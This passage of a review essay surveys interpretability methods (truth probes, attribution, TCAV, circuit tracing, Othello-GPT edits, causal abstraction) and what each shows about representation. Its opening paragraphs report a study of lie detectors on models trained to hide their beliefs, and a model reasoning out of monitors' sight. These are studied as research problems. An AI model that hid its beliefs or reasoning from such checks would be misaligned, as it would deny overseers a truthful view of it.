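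The difficulty persisted after LLaMA. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that adding context that should not affect whether a sentence is true often changes a truth probe's output. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute studied much larger models. Testing a lie detector requires models that believe the opposite of what they say, and the institute found that models other researchers had trained for this purpose often did not hold such beliefs. It therefore prepared 13 models whose hidden beliefs it could confirm in their written reasoning.

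When the institute merely prompted models to lie, all four of its detectors worked better on the more capable ones. This held across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On the 13 specially trained models, every detector that relied on activations or on the probabilities of output words did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because the institute had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. The institute concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

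One possible explanation is that the activation probes had learned the signs of being told to lie, which the trained models did not show. If so, the problem is the same as with negation, in that two things occurred together in one set of cases but not in another.

### Turning activations into words

A probe can find only a property that someone has labeled. Newer methods try to describe an activation in words without choosing a property in advance. For example, if a language model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a researcher might hope to find the word "spider" in the middle layers, even though it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

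Anthropic's Jacobian lens aims to read out intermediate concepts of this kind. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to produce a linear map, which researchers can apply to any activation in a given layer to get a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that addresses the distortion some positions cause in the average. They sort the activations into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine these using learned weights that mainly discard the clusters with poor readouts. They report preliminary results in which the new lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

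Like a linear probe, the lens reads an activation with a single linear map. It derives that map from how the network's calculations respond to changes rather than from labels, so its readout is more closely connected to how the network uses the activation. The connection is still loose, because an effect averaged over many texts may not occur in the text at hand. The lens also reads out only words from the model's vocabulary, so it will render a state with no matching word as some other word or as several.

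Anthropic introduced a more flexible method in December 2025. Its Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. An oracle is in effect a very large nonlinear probe, so it is open to the same doubt as Hewitt and Liang's probe with 1,000 hidden units. Because a language model has learned what texts usually contain, it might give a plausible answer with little help from the activation. Researchers could check this by substituting an activation from an unrelated text and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

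The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only its output can see less of how it reached an answer. Lindsey considers translating activations into text tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on it, but the team does not yet trust these tools enough to make them the main safeguard. A monitor that is sometimes wrong can still be useful, because a warning only has to prompt someone to look more closely. It takes stronger evidence to say that a particular state represents what its translation describes.

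### When a decoded label names the content

If a probe can read the label "cow" off a layer of an image network, the layer's state might represent cows or only correlate with them. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for representation that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Probing tests the first condition directly, but it bears on the second only by showing that the information is in a convenient format.

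Researchers can get better evidence by separating cows from whatever usually accompanies them. If the training photographs show cows only on grass, they can test the network on a photograph of a cow on sand. A state that still tracks the cow when the background changes is a better candidate for representing cows. The negated facts were a test of this kind, and the truth probes failed it. Such tests can rule out only the correlates that researchers have thought of.

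The third condition conflicts with the usual way of training probes. If a state can misrepresent, the network will sometimes mistake a horse for a cow. A probe that read the state correctly would then output "cow", which would count as an error because the photograph is labelled "horse". Training would push the probe away from what the state represents and towards what is in the photograph. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point about a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can be right every time by predicting the opposite of what the uncle says, so the forecasts can depend entirely on the uncle's advice without being his opinions.

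To find out what a state represents, researchers should therefore examine the network's mistakes in particular, and check whether the probe's output matches what the network does next. They also need a way to decide what counts as a mistake. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. As with the horse on a dark night, information alone does not make the response to outlets an error, but it is one if the area's task is to identify other people. Something other than the probe has to determine that task, as functional accounts of content would predict.

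A further test is whether a state encodes how the decoded concepts are related. The linear representation hypothesis, a common view, holds that an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. Separate probes for "cats", "dogs" and "chase" could all be perfectly accurate on such a state, but no probe could determine from it which animal was chasing the other.

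McCoy and colleagues propose that networks pair each word with its role, such as subject or object, and add up the pairs. They found that vectors built this way closely approximate the states of seven large language models. If they are right, a state for "cats chase dogs" has parts that correspond to the words, and the way those parts are combined corresponds to who chases whom. This is a form of structural resemblance between the state and the sentence, and probes for single words would miss it.

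## What feature attribution shows

A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe found. Feature attribution starts from the network's output for a particular input and divides the credit for that output among parts of the input or units inside the network. If a network labels a photograph "cow", an attribution method gives each pixel a number for its share of the credit. A picture of these numbers, called a saliency map, might be bright over the animal or over the grass.

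### Dividing the credit for a product

Many methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output *F* changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Gradient times input gives each part *xᵢ* the credit

*xᵢ* × ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*.

This can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 without it. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input:

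(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when the features in a set *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With *n* features, feature *i* gets

Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)),

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the average change in the output when *i* switches from its baseline value to its actual value, over every order in which the features could switch.

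Take *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 6.

| Method | Credit for *x* | Credit for *y* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 3 | 3 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 | 6 |

Gradient times input counts the whole output twice, attributing all of it to each factor, because the product would be zero without either one. Shapley values take into account both orders of switching the inputs on from 0. Switching *x* first changes nothing, because *y* is still 0, and switching it second adds 6.

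All three methods correctly imply that the output depends on both inputs, but none of the numbers indicates what *x* or *y* stands for. The credits would be the same whether *x* and *y* were the sides of a rectangle or hours worked and an hourly wage.

The credits also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), the output rises by 5, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values give 2 to *x* and 3 to *y*. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a baseline of zeros can give odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. The two methods can also disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

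Some versions of Shapley values give credit to features that a model ignores. These versions replace the baseline with an average over training examples that share the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, applied one to a linear model that predicted the progress of diabetes from ten measurements. The model ignored seven of them, but all seven received some credit. Non-zero credit from this method therefore isn't evidence that the output depends on the feature.

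There is a more basic limit for anyone interested in representation. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give the same attributions to any two networks that always produce the same output. One network might multiply *x* by *y* directly, while another computes

((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4,

which always equals *xy*. The second network has internal states for the sum and the difference, and the first need not. Integrated gradients still give 3 and 3 for both, so attributions to inputs can't show which internal states a network has, let alone what those states represent.

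### Saliency maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. This matters when a map outlines a bird and we take it to show that the network has picked out the bird. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, starting nearest the output and working back through 17 stages, and compared the new maps with the originals at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in sets of small images and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new images.

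Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries gradients back through the network, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The bird's outline stayed visible after several stages, but the correlation between the original and new credits fell to about zero almost at once when the comparison kept their plus and minus signs. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture's outline can show through even when the gradient is random.

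In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients, had already objected to an earlier version of the study. They pointed out that nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit is black. With a black baseline, those pixels get zero credit from any network, which raises the correlation. The earlier version had also ignored the signs of the attributions. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero.

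Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. If a picture contains a single object, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. They therefore combined two objects in each picture, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. By this test, guided backpropagation did depend on the learned weights.

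In a third reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues criticize the scoring. A method that produced pure noise would score extremely well, because its maps before and after randomization would never match. And if the early layers ignore a patch of lake, no change to the later layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation predicted how the output changed when they blurred parts of an image better than plain gradients did.

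These replies show that the test is a poor way to rank methods, but they don't justify using maps that stay the same whatever a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that such maps are useless for explaining a network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still recommends that researchers report a randomisation check, and advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's weights.

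### What a positive credit implies

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring from a feature's credit how changing that feature would affect the output can fail badly for any attribution method that is complete and linear. For example, such a method might give positive credit to a loan applicant's income even though a higher income would not raise the score from the bank's network. A complete method's credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. A linear method treats each feature separately whenever the model adds up separate functions of its features. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

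For example, if a function has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2, completeness alone fixes the input's credit at *f*(2) − *f*(0). One function might rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another rises from 0 to 1.5 when the input is 1.5, then falls to 1. Both give the input a credit of 1, but a slight further increase in the input raises the first output and lowers the second. A third function could rise and then fall to 0, giving the input no credit even though the output is still sensitive to it.

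Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a moderately rich class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, contains such a function for every combination of credit and nearby behaviour. No test based only on the credits can then guarantee better results than guessing. In their notation,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of a correct answer when the model does and does not have the behaviour in question. A coin flip scores ½ on both.

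The worst cases might be rare in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to small changes in the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance. They recommend instead changing the feature many times and observing the model's output. They calculated that for ten features, and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the effects they were looking for, without false alarms.

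*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) interprets the theorem as a consequence of overly general assumptions about the model. That interpretation is fair, since all the methods are correct for linear models, and someone with independent evidence that a network is simple near a given input can infer more. The theorem also still allows one modest causal inference. If integrated gradients give a feature non-zero credit, the output must depend on that feature somewhere between the baseline and the input.

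*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another. If cows always stand on grass in the training photographs, one network may rely on the cow and an equally accurate one on the grass. A faithful ranking would then differ between the two networks, so it would not be stable across retraining.

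### Sensitivity to a concept

Pixels are rarely what people want to know about. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors, that measures how sensitive an output is to a concept such as "striped":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Record a layer's activations for both sets, and train a linear classifier to separate them.
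3. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. For each picture of a zebra, multiply the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the activation by *v*. If the gradient is (0.4, −0.1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, so a small step in the striped direction would raise the score.
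5. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which the result is positive.

The first three steps amount to training a linear probe. The fourth measures whether the rest of the network responds to the direction the probe found, which a probe alone can't show. Any set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

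"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tested TCAV in a case where there was good evidence of the right answer. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were correct to varying degrees, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption had mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

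The method has the same difficulty with content as the probe, because whoever chose the examples also names the direction. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, and pinstripes ranked highest. The direction might therefore stand for business suits as much as for executives, and we couldn't tell which from a network's sensitivity to it. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that the vectors for different concepts can be entangled and that a vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

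The direction that best separates two sets of examples may also differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose stripes raise the first of two units by 1 and leave the second alone, but the units share random noise. A classifier can cancel the noise by subtracting the second unit from the first, giving the direction (1, −1). If the gradient of the zebra score is (0.2, 1), the calculated influence of stripes is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, although adding stripes would raise the score by 0.2. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports an error of this kind in a controlled test on pictures of birds, where noise in the usual type of vector made the positive influence of the concept "wing" appear negative.

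Even a correct score indicates little about the size of an effect. *α-TCAV* (2026) explains that the score measures how often the influence is positive. A concept that raised the zebra score slightly in every picture would therefore score 1.

### Tracing paths through a network

Attribution can also divide credit among a network's internal units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for language models at Anthropic. Single neurons in these models often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the original's neurons using a large set of units of which only a few are active at once. They call these units features, so here the word refers to vehicles. The credit that a source feature *s* gets for the activity of a later feature *t* is

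*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*),

the activation of *s* times the strength of its connection to *t*. The features and their credits form an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the model's next word.

The formula is again gradient times input, but it doesn't overshoot, because the researchers made the input to each feature a simple sum of contributions. They did this by holding fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much information each word receives from earlier ones. The product *xy* shows the drawback. If *y* is frozen at 3, the function becomes 3*x*, and *x* gets the whole credit of 6. Likewise, the graphs show what information moved between words, but not why the model moved it.

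In one example, an 18-layer model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The three main paths in the attribution graph ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for outputting each word's first letter to features for outputting "DAG". "National" had little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it acted mainly through attention.

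A graph describes the substitute network, which may work differently from the original. Without corrections, the largest substitute for this model chose the same next word as the original for only half of a set of test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose steps also match the model's internal steps. The corrections ensure only that the outputs match. Ameisen and colleagues therefore altered features in the original model and found that the effects generally agreed with their graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) made a similar check on three image generators by removing single features. The median rank correlation between the graphs' predictions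 and the actual effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, so the graphs were informative but inexact.

Naming the features is a separate step from attribution. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from a graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of the grouping and labelling of features, but only after attribution is finished. A label such as "say DAG" is usually based on when the feature is active or which words it promotes. Evidence about when a feature is active is correlational, like a probe's, and attribution adds the path by which the feature affects the output.

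*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) in effect applies the randomisation test to such labels. It studies sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a network's activations rather than imitating its calculations. In many settings, features from language models with random weights received automatic interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A feature that is easy to label may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

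### Dependence without content

Suppose an attribution graph shows that a network's answer "cow" depends heavily on one internal feature. This is evidence that the network uses the feature, which a probe alone could not provide. But if cows were the only animals on grass in the training photographs, the feature might respond to any animal on grass instead of only to cows, and its attribution score could be the same in both cases. The score also wouldn't reveal an error, because if a horse on a dark night activated the feature, the answer "cow" would be attributed to it just as when the answer is right.

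Attribution doesn't solve the distance problem either. In a network with one layer after another, a complete method can divide the same change in output among the pixels, among the units of the first layer, or among the units of a later layer. Each set of credits adds up to the full change, so the totals give no reason to choose one link in the causal chain as what a state represents.

Feature attribution may also fail to show whether a system uses structural resemblance. An engineer could set the separate switches of greenhouse controller A so that it heats exactly as controller B does at all four voltages. The voltage would then have the same Shapley value in both controllers, although only B uses the order of the voltages, because it subtracts one from another. Tracing the parts inside each controller could reveal the subtraction, but not that the voltages stand for temperatures.

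Attribution can therefore support the claim that an output depends on a state, if the method passes checks like those above. Establishing what the state represents takes further evidence, such as how the state behaves when the usual correlations no longer hold.

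## What changing a network's states shows

Attribution estimates how much an output depends on a state. Researchers can also test this dependence directly by changing the state while the network runs and observing the output. In an artificial network, this takes a few lines of code and leaves everything else unchanged, while in a mouse's brain it requires lasers and modified cells.

### Removing, replacing and pushing

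Ablation removes a state, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces it with the state the same network produces for a different input. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the state.

Suppose a tiny network receives a number *z*, which is either 0 or 1. Two of its units, *a* and *b*, both record *z*, but the output simply copies *b*. A probe can read *z* off either unit with perfect accuracy. Changing the units tells them apart:

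| Input *z* | Change | *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Ablate *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Ablate *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Patch *a* from a run with *z* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Patch *b* from a run with *z* = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Steer by adding 0.5 to *b* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only changes to *b* affect the output, so the network uses *b* but not *a*. A change that has no effect is harder to interpret. If the output were the larger of *a* and *b*, ablating either one alone would make no difference when *z* is 1, because the other would still determine the output.

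### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "E3". Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square that starts empty. The training data contained no board, no rules and no explicit information about which squares are neighbours.

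After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained on about 110,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To test whether the network had just memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

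They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than they did on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26% for the random network.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose there is a white disc on E6. They adjusted the activation *x* in small steps,

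*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the same board with a black disc on E6, and α sets the size of the step. Then they let the network carry on. An edit to one layer tended not to last, because the next layer also drew on unedited states from earlier moves and partly restored the white disc. They therefore edited five layers in turn.

For an edited board with *N* legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's top *N* predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors. Predictions made without the edit averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited boards. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and for these the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

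The network's later layers seem to work from the squares themselves, not just from a summary of the moves so far. In an ordinary game the moves determine the board, so the states could represent either one. But no legal list of moves leads to an unreachable board, and the network still predicted the moves that would be legal on it.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network's code for the board was simpler than it had looked. Linear probes trained to classify each square as "mine" (the colour of the player whose turn it is), "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. When the probes had to classify squares as black or white instead, linear ones never exceeded 75.0%, while nonlinear ones reached 98.7%.

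An example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 when a disc is mine and −1 when it is yours. A black disc gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's turns, so over a whole game a linear probe can't use the number to detect whether the disc is black. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the number with whose turn it is.

With these labels, steering could replace the step-by-step editing. When Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to change a disc's colour, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the nonlinear edits. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average was 0.02. But on any single turn "mine" means one colour, black on black's turns and white on white's, so one successful edit cannot show whether the direction stands for a player or a colour. The same direction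 works on both players' turns, which favours "mine".

The decoded board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. It may have a shortcut, since most empty squares late in the game are legal moves. But editing the board in late positions still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may use both the board and the shortcut. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board and that an unsupervised method matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

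None of these edits tests structural resemblance directly. Li and colleagues found that the probes' weights for neighbouring squares formed a pattern somewhat like the board's grid, though probes of the random network also gave a jumbled grid. But their edits changed what was on a square, not how the squares' vectors were arranged, so they don't show whether the network uses that arrangement.

McCoy and colleagues edited a language model's state for a sentence, which they approximated by pairing each word with its role. In the state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The words were the same before and after, so the network must respond to how they are combined.

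### Criteria for representation

These experiments bear on conditions philosophers have set for calling a state a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the three conditions mentioned earlier (information, use and misrepresentation) into tests. A state passes the test for information if a probe can read the property from it. It passes the test for use if an ablation that makes the property harder to read from the state also makes the network perform worse.

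Harding added two safeguards. First, the ablation should work against every plausible probe, since nobody knows which way of reading the state matches what the later layers do, and it should leave other properties unchanged. Second, performance should get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating the information about singular and plural makes these 50% each, the model was probably using it. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the edit has disturbed tense instead.

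Yetman gives four conditions, which he thinks are jointly sufficient but perhaps not necessary:

- Information: the state carries information about a feature.
- Exploitability: the system can use that information.
- Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- Role: the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Without the fourth condition, the list would count too many things as represented. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent that ink, because the ink has nothing to do with a traveller's route.

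Othello-GPT does well on both lists. The probes show that its internal states carry information about the board. The edits show that these states affect the predicted moves, and its correct predictions for unreachable boards suggest that the behaviour is robust. Edits based on two quite different probes had nearly the same effect, which partly provides the variety Harding wants. The low error counts also suggest that the edits left information about the other squares mostly intact, because legal moves depend on those squares too.

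### Making a network misrepresent

Yetman's list has no separate condition about error, but Harding's does, and researchers can deliberately create an error by editing a state. If E6 is white and an edit makes the state stand for a black disc there, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. The task sets the standard of correctness, because training rewarded the network for predicting the next move in real games, and all of those moves were legal. Interpreting the edited state as representing "a black disc or an edited activation" would make it accurate but leave the illegal moves unexplained.

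A stronger test would use one of the network's own mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the state so that probes classify the word as a noun, without changing other properties, and checks whether BERT now accepts the sentence. If it does, the original state misrepresented the word. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on championship games would suit this test, since about one in twenty of the moves it predicted was illegal.

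Even this test depends on "noun" being the right description of what the state normally tracks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a network that compares pairs of objects and gets one pair wrong. We can say that it computes "same or different" and made a mistake, or that it correctly computes a slightly odder function that gives the network's answer for that pair. The second description fits the network's behaviour perfectly. This is the disjunction problem again, with the odd function in place of "a cow or a horse on a dark night". Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the first description: it is simpler and so may predict new cases better, and a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error to correct.

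### Directions that nobody labelled in advance

The experiments above started from a property that someone had chosen. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation *h* as a weighted sum,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …,

with a large set of directions *d*, of which only a few have weights *f* above zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts that give a direction a high weight and name it accordingly.

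In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. As McCoy and colleagues recount, strengthening it made the model keep writing about the bridge. The direction affects what the model writes, but other directions might have had the same effect. In the tiny network described earlier, adding 1 to *b* has exactly the same effect on the output as adding 1 to *b* and 5 to *a*, because the output doesn't depend on *a*. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) cites work showing that steering directions are not unique unless researchers specify a reference, and that some directions can steer a network even though no probe can decode them.

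Evidence from 2025 about such features is mixed. In Anthropic's circuit tracing, editing features found with a closely related method generally had the predicted effects. But Heap and colleagues found that features were often about as easy to label in models with random weights as in trained models.

McCoy and colleagues also argue that a sum of separate features can capture who chased whom only if there is a feature for every pairing of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". They doubt that a model could learn so many. Their own method worked even for pairings they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject. This suggests that networks combine words and roles systematically, which a list of independent features would not capture, although many of those features may still be useful for steering or monitoring.

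### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can succeed through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Add a third unit, *c*, to the tiny network. It is 0 for every input, but the output is now *b* + 2*c*. A researcher believes that the network stores *z* along a diagonal direction that mixes *a* and *c* equally:

1. The input is *z* = 0, so *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, and so is the output.
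2. The researcher patches the diagonal direction from a run with *z* = 1, in which *a* is 1 and *c* is 0.
3. The patch divides the difference equally, so *a* and *c* both become 0.5.
4. The output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, exactly as if *z* were 1.

The experiment's apparent success is misleading, because the patch took information from *a*, which the output never depends on, and sent it through *c*, which normally does nothing. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called results of this type an "interpretability illusion", though other researchers have disputed how serious the problem is. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear methods link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

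Edits can also put a network into a state it never normally enters. If a unit's value is always 5 or 6, setting it to zero removes the information but also gives the later layers a value they never normally receive, and any drop in performance could be due to either. Patching avoids this problem for a single unit because it uses a value the unit normally takes, but it can still create an unusual combination, such as *a* = 0 with *b* = 1. Strong steering can push an activation far beyond its usual range.

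Unusual states are sometimes informative, though, particularly about structure. If the thermometer in the greenhouse example reads 2 volts, patching in one of the other usual voltages changes the heating under both controllers, so it doesn't distinguish them. Adding half a volt does, because controller B subtracts 2.5 from 3 and runs the heater at half its previous level, while controller A has no switch for 2.5 volts. B's sensible response to a value between the usual ones is evidence that it uses the order and spacing of the voltages, and A's lack of one is evidence that it relies on separate links.

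### When any algorithm fits any network

Researchers often want to know more than whether a network uses one state. They want to know whether it follows a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, makes this precise. Geiger and colleagues define it with two translations: τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network if, for every permitted change *i*,

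τ(result of running the network with change *i*) = result of running the algorithm with change ω(*i*).

A network might receive two pairs of shapes and have to say whether both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Given two circles followed by a star and a moon, it finds "same" and "different", so it answers no. If the first result is replaced with the one from another input, whose first pair is a square and a triangle, both results are "different" and the answer should become yes. Researchers patch the corresponding part of the network in the same way, replacing its state with the one the other input produces. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of trials in which the patched network's answer matches the algorithm's.

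The corresponding part is hard to find because networks usually spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore train a mapping to rearrange the activation, swap some of the rearranged numbers between two runs, and convert the result back. In early work, the mapping could only rotate the activation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. The proof makes four other assumptions: the inputs can be listed, different inputs always produce different states, every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

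Roughly, such a mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Since every input leaves a distinct state, the mapping can identify the input from the state and calculate any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, it can compute what the algorithm would output and put the network into a state that produces that output.

The experiments went further than the proof because they included networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stop just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The correct next word is "Juana". With flexible mappings, their algorithm for this task matched language models with random weights on 100% of the tests. On the task with pairs of shapes, the match with a small random network was over 80%.

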